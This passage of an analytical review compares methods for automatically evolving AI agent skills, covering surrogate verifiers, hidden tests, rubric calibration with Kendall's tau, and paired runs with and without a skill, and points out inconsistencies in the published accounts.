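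| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 | Rejected |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 | Rejected |
| 5 | 19 of 22 | Not run | Sent back for repair |
| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 | Finished |

The skill in round 1 used Box Least Squares (BLS), a standard method for finding repeated box-shaped dips in brightness. It allowed dips as short as 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes, so it also fitted noise. The output had other faults, and all 15 surrogate tests failed. Surrogate tests are most useful in cases like this, where they identify a broken skill without using up a hidden-test round.

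For round 2, the generator raised the shortest permitted dip to 0.05 days and combined the steps in one function. The skill passed all 15 surrogate tests, but the system didn't escalate it to the hidden tests because the generator hadn't finished its progress checklist. The system doesn't use a hidden-test round until the generator has ticked every item: inspecting the environment, creating the skill, rereading the full instruction for gaps, doing the task and writing a summary.

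In round 3, with the checklist complete, the skill reached the hidden tests and failed one of the four. The surrogate had run its own BLS analysis on the raw data and accepted any period within 1% of its result, which is 47 minutes either way for a period of about 3.24 days. The hidden tests required an exact match to five decimal places, and one unit in the fifth place is less than a second. The surrogate would therefore have accepted about 6,500 different five-decimal answers, only one of them correct.

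Zhang and colleagues say that the surrogate could not have inferred this threshold without access to the hidden tests. That seems too generous, because by their own description the task requires a period accurate to five decimal places. That requirement justified testing for the same precision, but the surrogate's BLS analysis was too coarse to produce a reference value good enough for such a test. A 1% tolerance was a sensible allowance for that error.

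After this rejection, the verifier added five tests to its suite, bringing the total to 20. The generator changed its detrending method and shortened the longest permitted dip to 0.15 days. In round 4, the new version passed all 20 surrogate tests but again failed one of the four hidden tests.

The generator then switched from BLS to Transit Least Squares (TLS), which fits the shape of a real planet's dip. The new skill searched for periods between 0.5 and 15 days, searched again within 2% of the best candidate, and compared the result with half and double that period. Meanwhile, the verifier had expanded its suite to 22 tests, including a comparison with its own BLS result.

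In round 5, the skill gave a period of 3.24156 days and the surrogate's BLS analysis gave 3.24158. The surrogate counted this difference of less than two seconds as a failure, although the skill's answer was more accurate. The surrogate had earlier accepted errors of 47 minutes. Its tolerance was now much stricter, but it was still using BLS, and a stricter tolerance only helps if the reference value is accurate enough to justify it.

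The episode also shows that information isolation cannot prevent the generator and the verifier from sharing a weakness. Both chose BLS without any contact between them, so both had the same trouble with precision. The surrogate's approval therefore meant little while they agreed, and its disagreement was misleading once the generator found a better method.

In round 6, the skill passed all 22 surrogate tests and all four hidden tests. The finished version has 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python. It tells the agent to use TLS, whereas the human-written skills for this task present BLS, TLS and a third method as equally good options.

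### Problems with the published account

Zhang and colleagues describe round 5 in two conflicting ways. In their summary of the trace, the surrogate catches a regression (a revision broke something that had worked before), which they cite as evidence that the surrogate saves hidden-test rounds. In their discussion of the surrogate's limits, they use the same round to show that the surrogate can't distinguish its own error from the generator's. Both accounts could be partly true, because three tests failed and Zhang and colleagues explain only the disagreement over the period. But they never identify the regression.

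It's also unclear how the skill passed in round 6. The surrogate's tests, including the comparison with an inaccurate BLS result, should have stayed fixed after round 5. Yet the skill passed them all and also gave the exact answer the hidden tests required. Perhaps the generator found a change that satisfied both sets of tests, or perhaps the verifier relaxed its comparison. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the surrogate's rejection in round 5 helped or just delayed a correct skill.

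The description of the hidden-test feedback as a single bit has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the switch from BLS to TLS to repeated "75%" feedback from the hidden tests. A generator that received one bit would know only that it had failed twice. A score of 75% would also suggest that the answer was nearly right and that one specific requirement was missing. The percentage may be the researchers' shorthand, since they could see the scores, and the wording of the prompt supports this reading. Two plain failures might also have been enough to make a capable model try another method.

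Either way, the hidden tests guided repair on this task more than the theory suggests. The surrogate reported no failures in rounds 2, 3 and 4, so its reports can have guided only the repairs after rounds 1 and 5. The generator changed its detrending method after the first hidden-test rejection and its search method after the second, both times just after the surrogate had passed everything. The most important edit in the run was therefore apparently a response to a hidden-test rejection.

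Zhang and colleagues also give inconsistent accounts of round 4. In their table, the generator had fixed the precision problem and the alias test failed instead, but in their description of the same version of the skill, the precision problem remained. It is therefore unclear whether the surrogate's five additional tests missed the same error again or missed a different one.

### A fresh run for every candidate

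In *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) also let the hidden tests decide, but they do not use the surrogate to choose which skills reach those tests. Their system, reSolve, addresses what they call the reproduction gap, where a skill succeeds during evolution but a fresh agent cannot get the same result with it. For instance, a model may solve a task through a lucky series of choices and record only some of them in the skill.

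The generator in reSolve can explore the files, run programs and solve the task before it writes anything down. In the main version of the method, it can also read and run the human-written skill for the task. When the generator finishes, the system freezes the skill folder and discards everything else, including the conversation, the record of commands and the altered workspace. It then restores the original workspace in a new container, an isolated software environment. A new agent running the same model has up to 1,200 seconds to do the task there with the frozen folder.

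Every candidate skill goes through this procedure, while CoEvoSkills does a fresh run only after a full surrogate pass. Liu and colleagues say the reproduction gap is built into current methods, which they say reward a skill for producing a solution once. This is not quite fair to CoEvoSkills, because its hidden tests are also run on a fresh agent's work. However, the surrogate in CoEvoSkills inspects files from the generator's run, while the one in reSolve inspects files from the fresh run and can therefore find errors caused by the new agent misreading the skill.

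The hidden tests and the surrogate evaluate the same output. The search ends if the output passes every hidden test; partial credit doesn't count. The surrogate writes its own executable checks, such as whether a required file exists, whether a table has the right columns, or whether a value is physically reasonable. It runs them on a temporary copy of the output so that they can't alter the files before the hidden tests run. Its score is the share of checks that pass, and the generator receives descriptions of the failed checks.

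The surrogate in reSolve can read the frozen skill as well as the output, so it can trace a malformed table to the script that wrote it, which the isolated verifier in CoEvoSkills cannot do. However, a mistaken assumption in the skill may carry over into the surrogate's checks. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, so it is unclear whether better diagnosis outweighs the added risk of bias.

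### How reSolve searches

CoEvoSkills revises one skill in a single chain, which can stay on a poor approach for a long time. The exoplanet skill, for example, used BLS for four of its six rounds. reSolve instead uses beam search, which develops several candidates side by side and keeps the most promising at each stage.

The search begins with four skills that the generator writes independently. To make them less alike, the system varies the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output differs between attempts. If none of the four passes the hidden tests, the system keeps the two with the highest surrogate scores. The generator then uses the descriptions of the failed checks to write two revisions of each.

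These four revisions then go through fresh runs and both kinds of test. If all of them fail the hidden tests, they compete with their two parents for the two places in the next stage, so a revision can't replace a parent that scored higher. The generator then writes one last batch of four, for a maximum of 4 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidates, each with its own fresh run and hidden-test verdict.

If no candidate passes, reSolve uses the highest-scoring one. It also has a keep-better rule, which keeps the human-written skill for a task unless the evolved skill does better. In the reported results, Liu and colleagues apply this rule to the same final trials that supply the score, so some of the improvement comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores.

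The fresh runs may also influence what the skills look like. All 77 evolved skills that reSolve kept contained at least one executable file. Liu and colleagues think selection explains this, because a script runs the same way each time, while written advice leaves choices to the next agent. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of reSolve without fresh runs. CoEvoSkills also produces skills with scripts, but its generator is prompted to write them.

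### Gate, critic and ranker

A surrogate can have three roles in these systems. As a gate, it determines whether a skill may go on to the hidden tests. As a critic, it describes defects for the generator to repair. As a ranker, it selects which of several candidates the generator should develop further. SkillOpt also has a gate, but it compares scores on held-out tasks instead of using a surrogate.

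| Feature | CoEvoSkills | reSolve |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate acts as gate | Yes | No |
| Surrogate acts as critic | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate acts as ranker | No | Yes |
| Surrogate can read the skill | No | Yes |
| Run that the surrogate inspects | The generator's | A fresh agent's |
| Surrogate tests | Fixed during repairs, stronger after a false pass | New for each candidate |
| Most hidden-test verdicts per task | 5 | 12 |

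The surrogate's role determines how much harm its mistakes do. In CoEvoSkills, a false alarm keeps a correct skill from reaching the hidden tests and prompts the generator to change it. The surrogate's comparison of periods in round 5 may have done this. In reSolve, the same false alarm would be harmless, because the skill would go to the hidden tests regardless of its surrogate score, pass them and end the search.

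False passes are a greater problem for reSolve than for CoEvoSkills. When CoEvoSkills sends a faulty skill to the hidden tests, it loses one of its five rounds, but the failure prompts the verifier to write harder tests. In reSolve, a candidate that passes every surrogate check but fails the hidden tests has a perfect surrogate score, so it is sure to rank high and will probably receive half of the next batch of revisions. The surrogate has no defects to report, so the generator has to revise the skill without guidance. The surrogate writes new checks for the revised versions and might find the error then, but the hidden-test failure doesn't prompt it to make those checks harder.

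A ranker can be far too strict about whether a skill is finished and still put the candidates in the right order, provided that it is equally strict with all of them. reSolve makes the ranking less reliable by writing a new test suite for each candidate, since a skill that passes nine of ten easy checks will outrank one that passes seven of ten hard ones. Liu and colleagues accept this in exchange for covering more of the task's requirements, and they call the score "a ranking heuristic within the beam, not a proxy for the grader reward". In CoEvoSkills, the fixed tests make successive versions easier to compare.

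A critic has to diagnose failures correctly as well as score them correctly. In round 5, useful feedback would have directed the generator to keep its answer and check the reference value. A report that blamed TLS could have sent the generator back to the worse method. Reading the skill may help a critic find the cause of a failure, but it would not have corrected the surrogate's own estimate of the period.

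Scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the surrogate's gate and critic together, and when Liu and colleagues removed only its ranking. Neither experiment isolates the value of the surrogate's advice.

### What the gate saves

In both systems, even a surrogate check requires running the skill. CoEvoSkills uses the generator's own run for this, so the gate saves the fresh run and the hidden tests that would follow it. On the exoplanet task, the surrogate's rejections saved two fresh runs, in rounds 1 and 5. The skipped run in round 5 might have shown that the skill was already correct.

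reSolve pays for a fresh run of every candidate, after which the hidden tests add little to the cost, because on SkillsBench they are ordinary scripts. This gives it up to 12 verdicts per task, though each additional verdict is also another chance for an unreliable skill to pass by luck. A gate would be more valuable where the verdict itself is expensive, for example if it required an expert's review or a laboratory experiment.

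## The view that the surrogate should be trained to agree with the hidden tests

When the hidden tests reject a skill in CoEvoSkills, the surrogate learns that its tests missed something but not what. On the exoplanet task, it then wrote stricter tests that rejected an answer better than the surrogate's own. Some researchers would correct the surrogate more directly, by comparing its judgements with the hidden-test results and revising its criteria where they differ. *SkillLift* (Kang and Wen, 2026) does this separately for each task. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of checks from failures on many tasks.

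### Why ranking might be enough

Kang and Wen began with a pilot study on ten tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long agent tasks. They evolved skills for ten rounds and ran each skill three times. Running the skills used far more tokens than revising them, and the gap between the best and worst skills stayed large throughout.

They concluded that the generator needs a low-compute way to compare versions of a skill between runs. The surrogate would only have to rank the versions in the same order as the hidden tests, not predict each version's pass rate, since the generator mainly needs to pick the better one.

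Kang and Wen also argue that learning a ranking takes fewer hidden-test results than learning exact scores, and they cite research on learning from human preferences. But people are often asked for comparisons because comparisons are easier for them to give than scores. Hidden tests return scores anyway, and SkillLift computes its ranking from those scores, so using a ranking doesn't by itself reduce the number of test runs. If ranking helps, it is more likely because exact scores are noisy and a surrogate trained to match them would learn some of the noise.

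### A rubric of yes/no criteria

SkillLift's surrogate is a rubric of 5 to 15 yes/no criteria. Each has a whole-number weight, from 1 to 5 for a merit and from −1 to −5 for a flaw. A model called the verifier reads the skill and decides which criteria apply. If hᵢ is 1 when criterion i applies and 0 when it doesn't, and pᵢ is its weight, the score is

R = (Σ pᵢhᵢ − S_min) / (S_max − S_min),

where S_max is the sum of the positive weights and S_min is the sum of the negative ones. This keeps the score between 0 and 1. A rubric for the earlier accounting task might look like this:

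| Criterion | Weight | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires US dollars even if all orders share a currency | +4 | No | Yes |
| Includes a check for refunds | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Requires rounding to cents | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Allows a total in another currency | −3 | Yes | No |

Here S_max is 7 and S_min is −3. The first version's weights add up to 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so it scores (0 + 3)/10 = 0.30. The revised version scores (7 + 3)/10 = 1. An empty skill would also score 0.30, because it has neither merits nor flaws.

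Unlike the surrogates in CoEvoSkills and reSolve, SkillLift's verifier judges the skill without running it. Each check therefore takes only one model call, but the verifier can't detect errors that appear only in the output. For the earthquake task, it could check whether the skill explains where to find the boundary coordinates, but it would miss that the distance was off by 316 km. Its prompt forbids credit for good intentions without a workflow to carry them out, but a plausible script with a bug could still get full marks.

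### Revising the skill, then the rubric

The inner loop revises skills without running them, and the rubric stays fixed throughout. It starts with the best skill so far, called the champion. The generator picks three directions for improvement, such as better error handling or a different use of tools, and writes a new version for each. It then revises each version to meet the criteria that version misses, and keeps a revision only if the rubric score doesn't fall. The loop ends when all three versions score at least 0.85 or after two steps.

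The outer loop runs the three new skills and scores them with the hidden tests. The champion's score is already saved, so there are four skills to rank. If the rubric's ranking differs too much from the hidden tests' ranking, another model, the rubricator, gets both rankings, the scores and the verifier's answers for each criterion. It can rewrite the rubric up to twice.

The skill with the highest hidden-test score then becomes the champion, regardless of its rubric score. A bad rubric can waste a round, but it can't make the system replace its champion with a skill that scores lower on the hidden tests. SkillLift runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the champion's hidden-test score reaches about 0.9.

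### Measuring whether two rankings agree

SkillLift compares the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). For every pair of skills, it checks whether the two rankings put the same one first. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n skills, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical rankings give τ = 1 and reversed rankings give τ = −1. Four skills form six pairs. Suppose the hidden tests rank the skills 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rubric ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The rankings differ only in the order of skills 2 and 3, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

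The rubricator has to rewrite the rubric if τ is below 0.9. Kang and Wen describe this threshold as near-perfect agreement, but with four skills and no ties, the rankings have to match exactly to reach it, because the next possible value below 1 is 0.67.

Even an exact match is weak evidence that the rubric is good. A random ranking of four skills would match one time in 24, and the rubricator is given the correct order before it rewrites the rubric. With up to 15 criteria to adjust, it may well find some that happen to rank these four skills correctly. A better test would be how well the new rubric ranks the next round's skills before the rubricator is given their results, but Kang and Wen don't report this.

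The hidden-test ranking can also be wrong. Suppose two equally good skills each pass half the time. If each runs three times, their pass counts will differ 69% of the time. The rubricator would then look in the text for a difference to explain a gap caused by chance.

### What happens when skills tie

In the formula Kang and Wen print, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. If the hidden tests tie one of the six pairs, τ can't exceed 5/6, or 0.83, which is below the threshold. This is true even if the rubric ties the same two skills and gets every other pair right.

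| Hidden-test results for four skills | Tied pairs | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|
| Four different scores | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two equal scores, two others | 1 | 0.83 |
| Two passes, two fails | 2 | 0.67 |
| One pass, three fails | 3 | 0.50 |
| Four fails | 6 | 0.00 |

Pass/fail verdicts make ties very common. If each skill runs once, four skills share only two possible scores, so the printed formula can never reach 0.9. With three runs each, the four skills avoid a tie only if their pass counts are zero, one, two and three.

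*Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to assess automatic translation metrics, describes the same problem. In its example, one metric misranks one of 15 pairs and another misranks six. Existing versions of Kendall's correlation score the first metric about the same as the second, or lower, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. The study proposes instead counting the share of pairs a metric gets right, including ties.

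SkillLift's software probably doesn't use the formula exactly as printed. In an appendix example about finding unnecessarily cancelled database transactions, the first four skills scored 0.85, 0.35, 0 and 0. The printed formula could give at most 0.83, which is below the threshold, so the rubric should have been rewritten. Yet Kang and Wen say the rubric was already aligned and never changed. A common version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties would give 1 if the rubric also tied the last two skills, or 0.91 if it separated them but ranked the rest correctly, and both values are above the threshold.

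Kang and Wen define a skill's score as the share of its runs that succeed, but three runs can't produce the scores of 0.85 and 0.35 in this example. The hidden tests apparently gave partial credit, which makes ties rarer but gives the system more information than a pass/fail verdict would.

No adjustment helps when every skill scores zero, because there is no order to match. Under a sensible rule in the appendix, the rubricator must treat equal scores as ties and, if the hidden tests don't separate any of the skills, change the rubric only to repair formatting errors.

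### The paratransit case

SkillLift's main case study doesn't seem to follow that rule. The task is to schedule 515 paired trips on 32 vehicles for a paratransit service, which provides door-to-door transport for people who can't easily use ordinary buses. Each trip has time limits, and vehicles aren't allowed to travel directly between certain stops.

The initial skill scored zero because it never replayed each vehicle's planned stops in order. The number of passengers on board depends on who got on and off earlier, so a schedule can look fine when each trip is checked separately and still overfill a vehicle partway through its route.

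The first rubric missed this. Its criteria covered the data format, forbidden connections between stops, and drop-off times. The generator improved its skills against these criteria, but every candidate still scored zero on the hidden tests.

The rubricator then replaced the criteria with new ones that required the skill to track capacity from stop to stop, check every trip against all the constraints, and reject inconsistent routes before reporting a schedule. In the next round, a skill that included these steps got a perfect score.

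This is a good example of a better rubric leading to a better skill, but the improvement can't have come from matching a ranking, because all the scores were zero. Under the appendix's rules, the rubricator should have kept the rubric in that case. Those rules also never allow it to remove positive criteria, while the main text allows it to remove criteria that keep disagreeing with the hidden tests.

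According to the main text, the rubricator can receive optional feedback from the hidden tests, which might have pointed to the capacity problem. Or it may have reread the skills, using the information that they had all failed, and identified what was missing. The published account doesn't make clear which happened.

### Ranking or predicting scores

Four failures do contain some information that a ranking discards. If the rubric gives several skills 0.85 and they all score zero, the rubric is much too lenient. A surrogate trained to predict scores would have a large error to correct, but one trained only to rank skills would have none. Neither method would identify the missing capacity check, but score prediction would show that something was missing, as a single fail does in CoEvoSkills.

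Kang and Wen tested score prediction by using it in place of ranking, with the same number of hidden-test evaluations. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 2.7 points with both GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1, and by 5.3 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This slightly favours ranking, but 2.7 points on 87 tasks is only between two and three tasks, and they give no margin of error for the comparison. Stopping rubric revision altogether lowered scores more than this replacement did on all three models.

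Their explanation is that absolute scores are noisy and hard to compare between tasks of different difficulty. The concern about noise is reasonable, but the one about difficulty is less convincing because each rubric only has to compare skills on its own task.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, provide related evidence from outside skill evolution. Their agent delegates parts of a task to copies of itself and writes a rubric for each part before the copy starts. They train the model's weights so that its rubrics score successful attempts above failed ones. Only pairs of attempts with different outcomes count toward the measured agreement, and the training skips any group in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

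This training raised the average success rate from 72.3% to 74.8% on a crafting game and from 51.1% to 60.3% on a set of text-based coordination tasks. Spreading the scores widely doesn't help if their order is wrong, and success on the crafting game fell to 65.8% when Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that did so.

These results support training a rubric against verified outcomes, but they don't compare ranking with score prediction. The training also used at least tens of thousands of checked outcomes, while SkillLift rewrites a rubric after seeing four skills. With so few examples, it is much easier to learn a pattern that fits only those examples.

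A different objection is that a rubric shouldn't always agree with the verdict. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can pass by trial and error after choosing the wrong skill or skipping required steps. Their rubrics score how well an agent selects, follows and combines skills and checks its work, while the hidden-test verdict remains a separate signal. A run must both pass and have a high rubric score to be used for training.

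This is a better way to judge whether an agent used its skills properly. But for choosing which version of a skill to run next, the pass rate is what matters, so SkillLift's target makes sense if the hidden-test scores are reliable enough.

### Learning what to check from graded failures

VeriHarness checks reports, spreadsheets and other work that may have no simple test. The same model does the work and checks it, but it uses a separate library of skills for checking. Each skill describes a common error and how to look for it, sometimes with a script.

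For each task, the verifier receives ten attempts. One session investigates the claims that differ between attempts, and another tries to disprove the claims they share. For example, if two attempts report revenue of $100 million and a third reports $120 million, the first session might find that the lower figure comes from a draft and that the final report gives 120 million. The second might find that the currency should be euros, although all the attempts used dollars. A third session then picks the best attempt and corrects it.

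The second session exists because agreement among attempts is a poor guide to correctness. Zhang, Han and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

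To improve the library, Zhang, Han and colleagues use about three-quarters of the tasks for development and hold out the rest. The model reads the development failures, including its record of what it checked and the grader's verdict on each item. It proposes three to five new libraries per round. An automatic filter rejects any that contain task names, development file names or reference answers. The best remaining library replaces the current one if it does at least as well on the development tasks.

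They compared four libraries: an empty one, a human-written one with 18 skills, and the evolved version of each. The table shows how much evolution raised the score on held-out tasks, where the verifier had no access to the grader.

| Starting library | Gain on APEX-Agents | Gain on SpreadsheetBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +11.0 points | +5.7 points |
| Human-written | +6.8 points | +3.7 points |

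The library that started empty ended up better than the original human-written one on both benchmarks, and the one that started from the human-written skills did best. The results are promising because they come from new tasks, but Zhang, Han and colleagues do not establish that the differences are statistically significant. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, so the held-out set can't have had many more than 120, and a gain of 6.8 points would be about eight tasks. The scores are also for the corrected work, so they combine better checking with better editing and don't directly measure how often the verifier agrees with the grader.

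The contents of the libraries give a better idea of what the verifier learned. Of 95 checks in the evolved libraries, 48 made a general human-written check more specific and 42 were new. One check for growth rates compares the years in the label with the years in the formula.

The verifier had often recalculated a shared value, got the same answer and accepted it, even though the grader marked it wrong. The most interesting new check, now in the libraries for both benchmarks, is an instruction not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation. The single fail bit in CoEvoSkills would not have revealed this mistake.

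### What these methods need

Both methods get more out of the hidden tests than CoEvoSkills does, but they also need more from them.

| Requirement | CoEvoSkills | SkillLift | VeriHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result used to correct the surrogate | One fail | Scores for several skills | A verdict on each graded item |
| Work needed for a correction | One skill | Four skills on the same task | Ten attempts on each development task |
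| Separate development tasks | No | No | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues report that CoEvoSkills used an average of 2.4 hidden-test rounds per task, testing one skill per round. SkillLift needs scores for four skills before it can compare its first rankings, and at least two of those scores must differ. SkillLift is therefore poorly suited to very hard tasks on which every early skill fails, unless the tests give partial credit or the rubricator gets some other feedback.

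VeriHarness needs the most preparation because someone has to provide a set of similar tasks and a grader that marks individual items. Once the library is finished, the verifier can use it on new tasks without a grader. This would suit a company that has already reviewed a lot of similar work and wants to check more, but not someone who needs a skill for a single unusual task.

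## The view that skills can improve without any hidden tests

Someone who needs a skill for one unusual task may have only a task description and input files. CoEvoSkills would then have no hidden tests to run when its surrogate approves a skill, and SkillLift would have no scores to compare its rubric with. Some researchers therefore evolve skills without hidden tests and run them only afterwards, to measure how well the method worked.

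In what Yan and colleagues call open-world self-evolution, the generator may read the task instruction, inspect the input files and search public sources, but may not use hidden tests, reference solutions or human feedback. They argue that deployed agents often have only the permitted sources to learn from. If a task has hidden tests, someone has already worked out what a correct result looks like, which is often much of the work.

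The generator still needs some sign of whether a revision helped. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improving system can only be as good as the signal it uses in place of human judgement. For this signal, Yan and colleagues' OpenSkill uses facts from public sources, SelfEvoSkill compares runs with and without the skill, and Double Ratchet uses a metric calibrated on ten reference items.

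### Tests anchored to published facts

OpenSkill shares two researchers with CoEvoSkills and has a similar repair loop, but OpenSkill searches the web twice before it writes a skill. For the first search, a model reads the task and writes a query for function signatures, default settings, working code examples and common mistakes. A Google research agent then spends about eight minutes writing a background document, which another model uses to plan one to four skills.

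The second search collects facts for checking the work, which Yan and colleagues call verification anchors. An anchor might be the number of rows in a public dataset, the correct result for a small known input, or a way to check a calculation with different software. The search prompt includes the start of the background document and an instruction not to repeat it, which makes the tests less likely to depend on the same material as the skill.

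Anchors could help with errors that two sessions of the same model share. In the earthquake task, for example, a surrogate with coordinates from a published map of plate boundaries could reject the wrong distance. However, an error that appears on many websites could still get into both the skill and the tests.

As in CoEvoSkills, OpenSkill's surrogate can inspect the output files but not the generator's reasoning or code. It writes up to 60 exact assertions, using the anchors as its main authority and calculating other expected values from the input files. CoEvoSkills keeps its tests fixed during repairs, but OpenSkill's surrogate can fix broken tests and add more demanding ones between rounds, which makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

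When an assertion fails, a small model classifies the cause as a bug or a gap in knowledge. If the cause is a bug, such as a script writing the right distance into the wrong column, the generator gets only the surrogate's failure report. If the generator lacks information, such as which boundary dataset to use, OpenSkill runs another search and adds the result to the report, up to three times per task. A generator that lacks a fact could otherwise rewrite its code many times without getting closer to the answer.

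OpenSkill revises a skill until it passes every surrogate test or has gone through three rounds of revision. That limit also gave the best score when Yan and colleagues tried longer revision on another benchmark. OpenSkill keeps the latest version, even if an earlier one passed more of the surrogate's tests. Even without hidden tests, creating the skills for one SkillsBench task takes about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens.

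### What OpenSkill achieved

Yan and colleagues ran each finished set of skills five times with fresh executors and scored the results with the hidden tests. The table shows average pass rates on SkillsBench.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Best rival automated method | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human-written skills | 44.5% | 44.8% |

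OpenSkill came within three points of the human-written skills with both models. But none of the rival methods searched the web, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of better documentation from the benefit of the surrogate's tests.

The results also varied a lot between subjects. On health tasks, OpenSkill raised the pass rate with Opus 4.6 from 24.8% to 69.6%, but with GPT-5.2 it scored 27.9%, slightly below the 29.2% without a skill. On manufacturing tasks, it scored zero with both models, while human-written skills reached 46.7% with Opus 4.6. Its gains ranged from 1.1 to 7.3 points on two other benchmarks, SocialMaze for social reasoning and ScienceWorld for simulated science experiments, where agents already did much better without a skill.

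### Whether OpenSkill uses any ground truth

Yan and colleagues say that hidden tests play no part in creating the skills, but their appendix is inconsistent about this. They write there that OpenSkill never runs the hidden tests during revision, but also that a single pass/fail bit from those tests is used when the surrogate writes deeper tests. That bit would make OpenSkill much more like CoEvoSkills, because it could reveal when the surrogate's approval was wrong.

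The first account seems more likely. Yan and colleagues checked the logs and found no references to the hidden test files in the agents' work. The system recorded the hidden-test results only after the agents had finished, and the code overrides an earlier program's call to the hidden tests. The sentence about the bit may describe a feature of that earlier program.

Public sources can also contain the answer itself. OpenSkill removes the benchmark's name from its search queries, but the searches can still return answers published for other reasons. In the exoplanet task, for example, a search for reference values could return the planet's orbital period if astronomers had already published it. That would satisfy a user who wanted only that number, but a skill built around it would not help with another star.

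### Comparing runs with and without the skill

*SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), earlier called SkillAudit, starts with an existing skill and tries to find out which parts help. The log of a single run isn't enough to show this, because the agent might have done the same thing without the skill. The paper gives the example of a skill that tells an agent to push code changes straight to a project's main branch, although the project requires a separate branch and a review. The instruction is a likely cause if the agent breaks this rule only when it has the skill, but may not be if the agent also breaks it without the skill.

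The method therefore runs each task twice per round, once with the skill and once without it, using the same model, settings and starting files. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) provides some evidence that such pairs are informative. On a set of software tasks, adding skills changed the average pass rate by only 0.3 points, but the paired logs contained 522 instances of skills influencing the agent's behaviour. The same result also suggests that many changes in behaviour do not affect whether the agent passes.

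SelfEvoSkill needs a standard for judging which differences are improvements. Before the first run, a model lists the explicit requirements in the task description and writes code to check as many as possible. The checks cover things like file names, column headings, permitted values and numbers that code can recalculate from the input files. The model can't see the skill or any runs, and it leaves out any requirement it can't trace to the task description.

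The checks then stay fixed. They are narrower than the tests a CoEvoSkills surrogate writes, so they should raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. They are meant to reject revisions that break a stated requirement, and passing them doesn't show that a skill works.

After each pair of runs, evaluators use twelve prompts to compare the logs and output files. They check, for example, whether the executor followed the skill, whether the skill contradicts the task, and whether using it improved any step. They then classify the skill as helpful, neutral or harmful, and identify which passages the generator should change and which it must keep.

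The first comparison determines how much the generator may change. If the skill seems useful, the generator can make only local corrections. If the skill seems harmful or lacks important information, the generator can replace whole procedures, sometimes with steps from the run without the skill. Each revised version goes through another pair of runs. If any evaluator finds it harmful, or if it fails a fixed check, the system restores the last accepted version. The process allows at most five paired comparisons.

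### What a paired run can reveal

In one task, the agent must remove authors' names and other identifying details from academic papers while keeping at least 60% of the text. The human-written skill included an instruction to check that more than 80% remained, and its code stopped with an error below 70%, so it rejected work that met the task's requirements. SelfEvoSkill found the conflict and changed both limits to 60%, and the hidden-test score rose from 0 to 1.

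Comparing runs with and without the skill can also prevent an unnecessary edit. In a task about scheduling electricity generation, the run with the skill produced the cheapest valid schedule, at about $2.97 million an hour, while the run without it produced one at $3.09 million. SelfEvoSkill left the skill unchanged. Gao and colleagues also tried a version that made two runs with the skill and none without it. One of those runs contained an error unrelated to the skill, but the system attributed it to the skill, rewrote a working procedure and scored zero.

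Across all tasks, one run with the skill and one without it gave an average score of 64.0%, compared with 59.4% for two runs with the skill. Because both versions used two runs, this supports the idea that comparing runs with and without the skill is itself useful.

Chance can still make a single pair misleading. In a task about editing an Excel table inside a PowerPoint file, the skill required the agent to use a script that could erase the table's formulas. The first run with the skill preserved all six formulas, so the evaluators found no difference and made no edit. The next run with the same skill lost all six, and SelfEvoSkill then removed the instruction. It would have missed the problem if it had stopped after one pair.

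A paired run is also much less useful when both executors make the same mistake, such as reading the scanned object's coordinates as millimetres. Both runs would produce the same wrong mass, and a check that recalculated the mass under the same assumption would miss the error too.

### Why SelfEvoSkill's score needs a discount

Gao and colleagues tested SelfEvoSkill on an 89-task version of SkillsBench with Claude Opus 4.8. The average score was 40.9% without a skill, 56.7% with the human-written skills and 73.9% with the revised ones. These scores include partial credit on some tasks.

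Each figure uses the better of two results for every task, as judged by the hidden tests. In the first two conditions, the agent attempted each task twice, with no skill in one condition and the same human-written skill in the other. For SelfEvoSkill, two separate skills were evolved and each was run once. The hidden tests therefore determined which of the two finished skills counted towards the reported result, although they did not guide the revisions.

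This procedure probably favours SelfEvoSkill even though every condition gets two attempts. Suppose half the skills it evolves always pass and the other half always fail. Its average pass rate is 50%, but the better of two independently evolved skills will pass 75% of the time. Running one fixed skill twice wouldn't raise its pass rate if that skill always passed or always failed. A user without hidden tests couldn't tell which of two evolved skills to keep, so 73.9% overstates the pass rate that user should expect from a single evolved skill.

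The gain over human-written skills is still large, and the cases show that some edits fixed real defects. But SelfEvoSkill started from those human-written skills, so it already had expert guidance that OpenSkill had to search for. The results show that paired runs can improve an existing skill, but not that they can produce a good one from a task description alone.

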